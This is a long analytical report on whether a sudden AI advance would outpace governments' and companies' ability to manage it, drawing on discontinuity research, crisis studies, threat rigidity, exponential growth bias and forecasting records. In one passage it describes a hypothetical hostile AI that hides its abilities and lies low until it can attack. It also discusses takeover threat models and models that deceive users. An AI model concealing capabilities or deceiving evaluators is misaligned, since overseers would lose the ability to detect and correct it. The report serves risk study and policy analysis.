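# Surprise and recovery after a sudden AI advance: whether a jump disrupts our ability to manage AI, and whether normal progress follows

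## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

A sudden AI advance is an increase in AI capabilities well beyond what earlier progress would have led people to expect. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how likely such an advance is and why it would matter. One concern is about power, since the first company or state to make the advance might gain a lead that nobody else could close. Another is that governments, companies and researchers plan around what they expect, so they could lack the rules, tests or safety methods to handle an advance far beyond their expectations. A simple reply to this second concern is that a jump surprises people once, and then progress continues at its usual pace.

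Both the concern and the reply go back to a discussion in early 2018. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace (2018) of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, asked whether advanced AI would let a small group of people, or AI systems themselves, take over the world. She thought a takeover was possible without a step change in technology, but less likely. She therefore began collecting reasons to expect a step change near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* presents these reasons and lists three things that a jump makes more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single important moment of deployment, and "other very sudden and surprising events". AI Impacts adds that the first two arguably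 require a large jump. Surprise is less closely tied to a large jump, because even steady progress can surprise people who misread it. The discussion around Grace's post took up that point.

### The argument about surprise

Much of the 2018 debate was about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger systems, and most of it concerned time. People asked how big a lead one team would need to dominate the others, and how long researchers would have to solve the hard problems of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Both can be measured in calendar time or in doublings of the world economy, and the two units can give quite different impressions. The argument about surprise involves another quantity, the gap between what a given group expected and what happened. According to this argument, a wide enough gap disrupts people's ability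 to manage the advance.

How wide the gap gets depends on the shape of the curve. The argument assumes that people extend the recent past in a straight line because most things in daily life change at a fairly constant pace. In an old parable, a king agrees to pay one grain of rice on the first day and to double the payment every day after. On the tenth day he owes 512 grains, about a spoonful. On the thirtieth he owes nearly 537 million, which he could have calculated on the first day because the rule never changed.

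This report distinguishes three kinds of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the time a quantity takes to double stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks. The textbook form is x(t) = C/(T − t), where each doubling takes half as long as the one before and x approaches infinity as t approaches the date T. A physical process might follow this formula for a while, but it can't do so all the way to T.

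A jump in a linear curve surprises the average person once, after which progress returns to its usual rate and things are mostly fine. An exponential curve that looked linear for years can surprise an inattentive person even without a jump, once it visibly bends upward, and a hyperbolic curve does so more severely. The difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth may not matter much to someone who pays attention, though the argument doesn't settle this. An exponential curve with a jump is worse than one without, because people who were already underestimating the slope also face a sudden rise.

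So the reassuring half of the argument applies only to jumps on linear curves, not to jumps on curves that were already accelerating.

Surprise among the leaders of AI companies matters more to the argument than surprise among the general public, because the leaders' beliefs affect whether they race one another and whether power ends up with one actor or several. At least some of them presumably watch the field closely, but they have many other things to watch, and a reasonable observer could still mistake the early part of a hyperbolic curve for an exponential, or even a straight line.

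The question also depends on the distinction between a *level shift* and a *rate change*, which economic growth can illustrate. Suppose an economy that has been growing exponentially has one extraordinary year. In a level shift, growth then falls back to about its old rate, leaving the economy several years ahead of schedule but otherwise unchanged. In a rate change, growth stays faster than before, but on the day of the jump this looks the same as a level shift.

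### Discontinuities and their size in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level predicted from past progress. To find one, a researcher picks a measure, collects its record over time, extends the earlier trend and compares the new value with the extension. The size of the jump is the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate. If chess programs had been gaining 40 rating points a year (an invented figure) and one program gained 200 at once, the jump would be worth five years. For an exponential trend, the researcher counts doublings instead. If a measure that used to double every two years suddenly grows eightfold, it has doubled three times, which is six years of progress.

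AI Impacts uses computer chess as its example. Its chart of ratings from the SSDF, a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another, shows a jump in 2007, which AI Impacts estimates was equal to a little over five years of progress at previous rates. The chart started the argument about surprise because it was hard to tell what kind of trend the jump had interrupted.

On the Elo scale, the usual system for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, whether the players are weak or strong. Ratings that rise in a straight line therefore represent odds that grow exponentially. AI Impacts admits that it uses judgment to decide how to extend a past trend. This is unavoidable, but it means that the size of a jump, measured in years of past progress, always depends on somebody's choice of curve and measure.

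One objection, which seems right, is that the jump itself can't be called linear or exponential. It consists of only two points, the values before and after, and any kind of curve can pass through two points. The question about shape therefore has to be about the surrounding trend. Finer data would complicate this a little. A chart with one point per year may show a sudden jump in 2007 where monthly points would show a short, steep climb followed by a return to something near the old slope, though the event would be just as remarkable.

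The choice of measure matters at least as much. By 2018 it was clear that skill at chess and general intelligence are fairly distinct, and people could learn little about anything else from five years of progress in one game. Before programs got good at chess, a person might have expected a leap in chess to bring general intelligence a good deal closer.

AI Impacts sets aside cases where a measure rises from zero. Such a jump is worth infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate, because that rate was zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for example, rose from zero on the first day of production. Every new product causes a jump like this on some measure, so these cases are common and mostly uninteresting. AI Impacts doubts that the first AGI would be an exception, a product that starts high on a measure that matters. It argues that if a new system had an ability that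 could revolutionize the economy, older and broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump, and an ordinary search for discontinuities would catch it. This argument depends on people having tracked those broader measures well, and AI Impacts concedes that it may have failed to look at them properly.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

A discontinuity is a break from trend. People use "sudden" to mean this, but also to mean a high rate of progress or a short stretch of calendar time, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about AI.

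The speed of progress, the size of a jump, the level reached and the calendar time taken are separate quantities. A measure that has doubled every three months for years is improving fast without any break in its trend. If a measure has barely moved for two decades, it can jump by twenty years' worth of progress and still reach only a modest level. Smooth progress can also take little calendar time. Even scenarios called "slow takeoff" may run their course within a few years, which is a short time for a legislature. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* separates similar quantities. It defines a transition period by comparing how much AI research speeds up with 1% more AI workers and with 1% more human workers. The transition begins when the AI effect passes a tenth of the human effect and ends when it passes nine tenths. Forethought thinks this could take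 anywhere from months to decades, and it treats the peak speed of progress afterwards as a separate question.

The three meanings differ in whether people would notice in time. A break from trend is easy to see, so it may alert people, though perhaps too late to be useful. Very fast progress without a break would also be hard to miss, since the world would be visibly changing. Gradual progress over a long period gives institutions the most time in principle, but people may get used to each change and never react. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a long dispute between two AI safety researchers, gives the usual argument for preferring gradual progress, which is that people can test systems slightly below human level, see how they behave and bring governments on board. It also says that the result would still be muddled and hard to control.

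### Before powerful AI and after it

The common phrase "hard takeoff" can mean either a jump that leads up to powerful AI or a burst of progress that starts from it. Ben Garfinkel (2020) coined a separate term for each in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines the first term, *sudden emergence*, as the hypothesis that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until a sudden jump produces extremely capable ones. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines the second, *explosive aftermath*, as the hypothesis that once the first highly capable system exists, AI will improve extremely rapidly to superintelligence, a level far above human ability. Issawiki also calls these a discontinuity *to* AGI and a discontinuity *from* AGI, respectively.

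Neither hypothesis entails the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Ordinary progress afterwards | Explosive aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden emergence** | One large surprise, then the usual pace from a higher level | A large surprise, with no pause in which to absorb it |
| **Gradual emergence** | No break, though people may still misjudge the curve | A long run-up, then rapid acceleration |

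For powerful AI, "one surprise, then normal progress" is the top left cell, sudden emergence without an explosive aftermath. The chess jump of 2007 was far too small to count as sudden emergence, but the same pattern can occur on any measure, so past technologies and narrower AI systems can serve as evidence.

The main argument for explosive progress after a jump is a feedback loop in which AI systems do research on AI, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the pace rises. AI Impacts notes that this involves no discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, although it might be hard to tell the difference from outside. It is also skeptical that the loop would accelerate out of control, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues instead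 that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. On this view, the disruption would not happen just once, even if powerful AI had arrived gradually.

### What each claim would need

The claim that surprise disrupts people's ability to manage AI is a causal claim, and it holds only if two conditions are met. First, the people with the power to act must have expected markedly less than they got. Forecasts made before the event are good evidence of this, while later recollections are much weaker evidence. Second, the lost time must have mattered. Surprise did not harm an institution's response if the institution would have done nothing with two more years of notice. *Warning time* is the interval between noticing that a capability is coming and its arrival, and *response time*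 is how long an institution needs to notice, decide and put measures into effect. A jump does harm through surprise when it cuts warning time below response time.

The hardest part is to show that surprise did the damage, rather than something that came with it. *takes on takeoff*, a later list of reasons to care about discontinuities, points out that safety methods that worked before a jump may stop working after it. That could happen even if researchers saw the jump coming. Some capabilities might be unmanageable with any amount of notice. The most telling comparison would be between two advances of similar size, one foreseen and one not, but such pairs are rare.

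The claim that normal progress follows a jump is easier to test, at least in its first part, which is that progress continues from the new level at the same rate as before. Testing this takes a long stretch of data on both sides of the jump, because a few points soon afterwards are not enough to tell a level shift from a change in rate. The claim also requires people to raise their expectations to the new level, or the next ordinary improvement will surprise them again. Forecasts made after the jump would show whether they did.

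Even a perfect return to trend would not by itself make things "mostly fine". If the old trend was exponential, normal progress from the new, higher level means larger absolute gains each year than before. People also have to be able to cope with the new level while they catch up. They could clearly cope with a jump in chess ratings equal to five years' worth of progress, but they might not cope with a jump of the same size in a system's ability to break into computer networks, even if progress the following year was normal.

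## How surprise could weaken control of AI, and rival explanations of the danger

To manage an AI advance, a government, company or research group has to detect it, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. Surprise can disrupt every step, because people who expected a weaker system may run the wrong tests, interpret the results using old assumptions, decide in a hurry and apply rules that suited earlier systems. A jump also brings problems that have little to do with surprise, and some of them may matter more.

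### Detecting and understanding an advance

People mostly detect what they are looking for. Suppose an evaluation team expects the next model to find simple software flaws, so it writes a test full of them. If the model can plan a whole break-in, it will get a perfect score, and the team will learn only that the test was too easy. An AI system might also hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff. In the argument, a hostile AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year, so observers would see little progress right up to the attack.

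Early detection doesn't help if nobody acts on it. After the Second World War, scholars tried to explain why countries kept failing to respond adequately to warnings of an attack. Many focused on events like Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War, according to *The study of surprise attacks*. Something similar could happen with AI if a company's engineers see a jump coming months ahead, while legislators hear nothing or don't believe what they hear. The jump would then surprise the people with the legal power to respond.

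Those people also have to work out what they are facing. Charles Hermann pointed out in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) that decision-makers act on their own interpretation of a situation, which may differ from what an all-knowing observer would see. One government could treat a new AI model as a weapon while another treats the same model as a product.

### Threat rigidity

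In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a theory of how threats distort judgment, now known as threat rigidity. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarizes their theory that when something threatens people's vital interests, they take in less information through fewer channels, and control moves to fewer people at higher levels. Both changes push people toward the response they know best. The three researchers expected the same pattern in individuals, groups and organizations.

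At an AI company, this might mean that top executives take over the handling of an unexpectedly powerful model and put it through the release process that worked for the last one. A junior researcher with an odd test result would find it harder to be heard. Halinski et al. (2023), in *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, make the related prediction that managers who fear for their organization's survival will reward employees for adapting existing ideas and mark them down for radical ones. That would be a poor policy if the jump had made existing safety methods obsolete.

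In this theory, rigidity is only sometimes a mistake. As Psych Safety explains, a familiar response may be right when conditions change gradually, but it makes the threat worse when they change radically and past experience no longer applies. The theory predicts a different reaction when a group blames its own failings for the threat or doesn't expect to win. Cohesion then falls, leaders lose control and dissent appears. A company whose own model has become the threat might fit this case better, and some open dissent could be useful there.

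The evidence is mixed. The original paper only reviewed earlier research, and most of its evidence on individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. A later test, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats affected organizations' actions as the literature predicted, but opportunities did not. This matters for AI because the company that makes a jump may see it mainly as an opportunity. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies in which group members who felt threatened by a disagreement held on to their first opinions more rigidly and processed information with more bias than those who saw it as a challenge.

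Other results suggest that threat does not always cause rigidity. *Threat Isn't One Thing*, a psychology column, describes a preregistered study of 2,708 people in which threat changed the language people used but not their reasoning scores. Climate change made their writing more analytical, while disease and money worries made it more emotional. But writing about a threat is a weak substitute for facing one, so the study can't rule out rigidity in a real emergency. The case closest to an AI jump is an established firm facing a technological discontinuity. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action* argues that such firms respond actively and often innovate, although researchers usually conclude that they cling to the old technology. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of research on threat rigidity and found that many studies had strayed from the theory's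 assumptions. They asked future researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity.

That gap weakens the argument about surprise, because threat rigidity is a theory about threat rather than surprise. An organization could see a danger coming for years and still become rigid when it arrived. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* concludes that rigid responses often fail against a "large, unforeseen, new threat", but this phrase combines three properties, and a foreseen threat that is large and new might do just as much harm.

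### Surprised policymakers compared with prepared ones

A study of political crises comes closer to isolating the effect of surprise. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2009), Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton examined 81 crises that crossed borders or jurisdictions, including terrorist attacks, currency collapses and chemical spills. In 77 of them, the policymakers thought the threat was high. Hermann and Dayton sorted these 77 into four groups, based on whether the policymakers had anticipated the event and whether they thought they had time to respond, and compared how policymakers in each group made decisions.

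| How policymakers saw the event | Cases | Authority moved to top leaders | Policymakers developed several options | Each decision followed from earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated, with time | 39 | 46% | 65% | 18% |
| Surprise, with time | 16 | 67% | 83% | 33% |
| Anticipated, little time | 7 | 67% | 45% | 12% |
| Surprise, little time | 15 | 61% | 71% | 71% |

The effect of surprise depended heavily on how much time policymakers had. Those who were short of time and had not anticipated the event stuck closest to their earlier decisions, and all of them settled on one dominant view of what had happened. After the attacks of September 11, for example, policymakers readily saw the event as an "attack on America" and kept that view. Surprised policymakers who had time seemed to become more open-minded. About 90% of them were unsure how to resolve the crisis, but they were also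 the most likely to develop several options.

Anticipation could also cause problems. Policymakers who had a plan and little time tended to follow it without checking whether it fit the situation. Hermann and Dayton give the example of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which didn't surprise President George W. Bush. Until the levees failed and help arrived late, he believed that the new Department of Homeland Security would carry out its plans. AI institutions could make the same mistake if they prepared carefully for one kind of advance and a different kind occurred.

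The surprised policymakers with little time judged 53% of their own decisions moderately or highly successful, while those who had anticipated events were mostly disappointed with theirs. Hermann and Dayton suspect that people in a close-knit group under time pressure are less likely to see that they could have made a mistake, so these ratings are weak evidence of good decisions. The data have other problems. Graduate students wrote the case studies, and the project discarded about 30% of them for poor quality. The group with anticipation but little time contains only seven cases, and one of its reported percentages is 12%, which isn't a whole number out of seven, so its percentages must rest on some other count.

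Other scholars of crisis came to put less weight on surprise. Charles Hermann's early work defined a crisis by threat, limited time and surprise, but according to *Crises in World Politics* (1982), he later stopped treating surprise as necessary. The research project behind that article omitted surprise from its definition of an international crisis, which was based on perceived threat, time pressure and the likelihood of military hostilities.

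### The pacing problem and the cost of surprise

After an institution decides what to do, carrying out the decision can take the longest. Legal scholars call the growing gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the *pacing problem*. Legislatures deadlock, agencies need years to write or revise a rule, and courts are slower still. As a result, some technologies fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no meaningful oversight.

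The gap can open without any surprise. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its start-up because they feared it might set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. The court refused to order a delay while it considered the case, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years. The start-up was no surprise, since physicists had been building the collider in public for about a decade, but if the fear had been justified, the judgment would still have come too late.

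Surprise and slowness can both delay regulation. Suppose a regulator needs 36 months to write a rule and put it into force, and a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 12 months. A regulator that foresees this and starts today will finish 24 months after the capability arrives. One that learns of the capability only when it arrives will finish 36 months after. Surprise accounts for only 12 months of that delay, and the other 24 are due to slowness.

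If the capability instead arrives in 40 months, the regulator that sees it coming finishes four months early, while the surprised one is still 36 months late, so surprise causes the entire delay. In general, if W is the warning a good forecaster could have given and R is the response time, foresight shortens the delay by the smaller of the two. Surprise therefore does the most damage when an advance was predictable years ahead and nobody with power predicted it, and much less when even the best forecaster would have had only a few weeks' notice.

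This calculation treats response time as fixed, which it isn't. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, and a shock sometimes spurs them to act when years of warnings did not. Surprise could even shorten the response time of an institution that would otherwise have done nothing.

### A decisive lead

One rival explanation is that a jump is dangerous mainly because it gives one party an advantage that nobody else can overcome. Suppose everyone knows that a company will finish an enormous data center next year and use it to train a system far better than any other, and no competitor can get enough chips to match it. The jump would surprise nobody, but the company would still have its lead. The warning would help others only if they had the means to bargain, pass laws or build faster.

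In the opposite case, a jump surprises everyone but gives nobody a lead. For example, researchers might publish an unexpectedly good training method that every large company copies within weeks. Institutions would then face all the problems that surprise causes, but the balance of power would stay about the same.

A lead can also grow out of smooth progress, without a jump, if progress is fast. A company that keeps its work secret for six months ends up only about 1.2 times ahead if capabilities double every two years, but four times ahead if they double every three months.

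In such a case, control over AI would change hands even if every institution kept working as planned, which suggests that surprise is secondary where the worry is about power. Military balances illustrate this. Charles Hermann wrote that a sudden change in one superpower's ability to deter the other would be a crisis for the whole international system. Advance notice might not calm such a crisis, since a state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens.

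A lead isn't always bad for control, either. Astral Codex Ten notes that after a sudden takeoff, a single careful developer could do everything right without having to lobby governments first. After a gradual one, competition among many companies and states would decide the outcome. The danger of a decisive lead depends on who has it and what they do with it, and surprise has little effect on either.

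### Lost trial and error

A jump may also deprive researchers of the chance to learn from mistakes that do limited harm. If progress is gradual, a model that deceives its users clumsily should appear before one that does it well. Researchers who test every new model for deception can then catch the clumsy one, study it and change how they train the next. A jump might skip the clumsy model. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as preparing every part of the solution blindly, before anyone has a system to try it on.

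Forecasts can't fully replace these experiments. A team might know the exact date of a jump and still have no system of intermediate strength to work with. Researchers might also be surprised by an ability in a model that is too weak to do harm and has no access to the outside world, but they could then study it safely for months.

Of the rival explanations, this seems the most serious for technical safety, because more warning doesn't create the missing evidence. But people who expect a jump can slow down, train smaller versions of the planned system and study those first, which fills in some of the missing steps. Some of the lost trial and error is therefore due to surprise. How much studying smaller versions would help depends on whether lessons from a weaker system still hold for a stronger one, and they may not.

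### Short calendar time

A third possibility is that there is too little time to respond. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent in the takeoff dispute, expects gradual progress, which he defines by economic growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Christiano predicts that it will double over a complete four-year period, at about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Even in what is meant to be the slow scenario, output would double in four years and could then double again in one, so legislators might fall behind even if they followed every step.

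The computer chess jump of 2007 was a surprise that left plenty of time, because nobody had to respond to it by a particular date. In the crises Hermann and Dayton studied, policymakers who were surprised but had time were the most willing to consider new options. If this carries over to AI, a jump followed by a quiet year might be easier to manage than smooth but very fast progress.

However, a short period with good AI assistants might allow more safety work than a long one without them. If capable but manageable AI systems arrive before dangerous ones, researchers could use them to do years of work in months. A jump straight to dangerous systems would deprive researchers of both the time and the assistants.

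### Change too gradual to notice

Some people worry about gradual progress rather than a jump, because people may get used to each small step and never react to the total change. Charles Hermann observed that a gradual shift in exchange rates could eventually transform relations between countries without counting as a crisis. AI could follow a similar course. Each release that causes no disaster makes the next warning sound more alarmist, and as companies and governments come to depend on the technology, turning back gets harder.

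Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If each of 20 successive releases has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An evaluator who looks at one release at a time sees only the 1%. A single dramatic step is easier to scrutinize because there is an obvious moment to stop and check, which gradual progress may never provide. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before the Large Hadron Collider started up, others checked whether it could destroy the planet.

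The reply is that people get used to something partly by learning about it. A release that does no harm is evidence that systems at that level are manageable, though not that stronger ones will be. Gradual progress also leaves a record. Institutions can decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards, and they can compare each new system with that fixed standard instead of with last year's model. After a jump, systems may have passed the standard before anyone checked. Institutions can correct inattention while change is gradual, but they can't recover the time lost to a jump.

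Even so, the world may change during the extra time institutions have to prepare. Lizka, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people prepare for advanced AI as if it will arrive in a world much like today's. If earlier AI systems have already changed politics, research and public opinion by then, much of that preparation could be almost worthless. Institutions might need plans for governments that can't cope, or for a sudden increase in political will to act. Lizka therefore thinks that predicting which changes come first is at least as important as predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

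### Slow adoption as a cushion

All of these dangers look smaller if a jump in capability takes years to affect the rest of society, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue it will in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own obstacles, and adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in medicine. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around electric motors. On this view, even if a jump surprised researchers within a week, its effects on everyone else would spread over many years, giving them time to adjust.

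This is a good argument about hospitals, schools and most workplaces, but slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on wide use. Yudkowsky thinks a catastrophe could come before self-driving cars go on general sale, because governments can delay the cars for years but a catastrophe doesn't need their approval. Slow approval could also make surprise worse, because people who judge AI by its effects on the economy would see little change even as the systems inside the laboratories became far more capable.

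Some dangerous uses of AI require only one willing user. A criminal group can start using a new hacking tool the day it gets one, and an AI company can use its newest model for its own research before outsiders know the model exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Over several years, that may keep attackers and defenders roughly even. In the months after a jump, however, the obstacles that slow adoption also slow defenders. A hospital may need a year to test and install new security software, and attackers can strike during that time.

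## Why advances surprise people, even on a steady trend

An advance surprises people when they misjudge what is coming, whether it follows a steady trend or jumps ahead of it. Some of the reasons AI keeps surprising people are psychological. Others involve how researchers measure AI and who gets to see a new model first.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue short, exponentially growing series of numbers by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave an answer below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them first did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, illustrates the task with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and should reach 22,026 five years later.

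If a series grows as y = e^(bx), its value multiplies by e^b every year, but people answer as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). Here α is close to 1, and β is about 0.20 when the series is shown as numbers and 0.04 when it is shown as a graph. In the example, b is 1, so the index multiplies by about 2.7 a year. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 assumes it multiplies by only about 1.2 and expects it to reach about 400.

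Timmers and Wagenaar then inverted the series, giving 35 students 21 falling ones with 30 seconds for each. Among those who had to predict the final value, the best quarter got it right, although the worst quarter did no better than people usually do with rising series. Many measures of growth have a falling counterpart, which for AI could be the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the 1975 experiment had serious design flaws, which researchers overlooked when they cited it during the COVID-19 pandemic. He accepts its conclusion, though, and later experiments support it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele asked people how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. At 26% growth a day there would be almost a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000. Another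 group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same speed, and their median guess was 256,000. The errors were smaller when growth was slower. People who heard "9% a day" guessed 5,000 when the answer was about 12,900, while those who heard "doubling every eight days" guessed slightly too high.

People who know about this bias still show it. In an experiment by Schonger and Sele, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants asked to estimate case numbers thought that other people would guess too low, and then mostly guessed too low themselves. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that a longer record doesn't improve estimates either. People even misremember growth they have just lived through. In March 2020, participants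 in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated case numbers for the previous five days. Their average estimates formed nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

People seem to misjudge trends only when they curve. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

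All these experiments measure quick intuition, but a professional forecaster can use a calculator. Most real exponential trends also level off eventually, so expecting growth to slow is often sensible. Exponential growth bias therefore explains why a busy legislator is surprised better than it explains why an AI researcher who plots the data every month is.

### Crossing a threshold in another quantity

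Smooth progress in one quantity can cause a jump in another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found two clear cases of this in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ships held the record until the end of the First World War, and passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years. Planes were improving too, but none could compete until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. It took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

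The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners matched around 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little for Grace to count as a substantial discontinuity. But planes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic for another 16 years, so all the improvement in their speed over that time appeared in the transatlantic record at once.

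A larger jump came in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Early missiles flew at about 11,000 miles an hour, which cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a high initial speed to travel far. Over flat ground with no air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is v/√2, or √(gR/2). For 1,600 miles, that is almost 8,000 miles an hour, which agrees with Grace's estimate of about 7,000 knots. No ballistic missile could cross the Atlantic at the speed of a bomber, so the first one to cross it had to beat the previous speed record by the equivalent of hundreds of years of progress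 at the earlier rate, unless planes had already become that fast.

Grace thinks that someone watching the trends could have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and forecasters could use physics to calculate the speed a rocket needed for intercontinental range. But they had to follow rockets while rockets still couldn't carry weapons across the Atlantic. Someone who tracked only the record for transatlantic weapons delivery would have seen slow progress right up to the test.

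AI could have similar thresholds. A company may get little out of a coding system if a person has to check every change carefully, so years of steady improvement might barely change how the company works. If errors then become rare enough that spot checks suffice, the company could hand over much of its programming within months.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Developers can forecast a language model's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts text, quite well. Loss falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) points out that this curve is of little use for predicting what a model will be able to do. Its example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1%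 of the additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80% right.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will answer about 3% of questions correctly. At 70% per digit it will answer about 17% correctly, and at 90% about 59%. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points at each step, but the test score rises by about 14 points and then by about 42.

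This makes the leap predictable only for someone who measures the finer skill. The abrupt measure is often the one that matters in practice, because users need the whole answer and a program with one wrong line may not run. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss and its success rate on a set of coding problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) later found that several seemingly sudden abilities rose along smooth S-shaped curves, which they could forecast from weaker models. Their method works only for abilities that someone has already thought to test.

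Even people who follow the scores can misread them when they are close to zero. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. He hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

AI companies know about their own advances before the public does. In October 2015 the Go program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional player, in matches that its developer, DeepMind, kept secret until the following January. Before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 30% chance that an AI would beat a top human player in 2016. Afterwards they gave about 90%. The whole increase came from news that DeepMind had had for months, not from a sudden improvement in the program. Earlier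 hints from DeepMind's chief executive may have already raised the forecast to 30%.

Language models have had similar delays. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had access to the model about seven months before the public.

Outsiders see a jump when the delay between building a model and releasing it changes. For instance, if a company keeps one model to itself and then releases its successor, two ordinary steps inside the company look like one big step from outside. If every model comes out six months after it is built, outsiders see the same curve as insiders, only later. Outsiders lose warning time in either case.

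People can also be surprised because they expect companies to keep results secret. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that asked forecasters to predict scores on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since these would draw scrutiny. That seems to be one reason the median forecast was 62%, while the best reported score reached 82%.

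### How well people have predicted AI progress

Recorded forecasts show how much AI progress surprised different groups. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, paid forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from high school to professional level, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of contest problems, they expected a rise from 7% to 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was startled by how much progress they predicted, but a Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he reported that progress was slower than forecast on only one test, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

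A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
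|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

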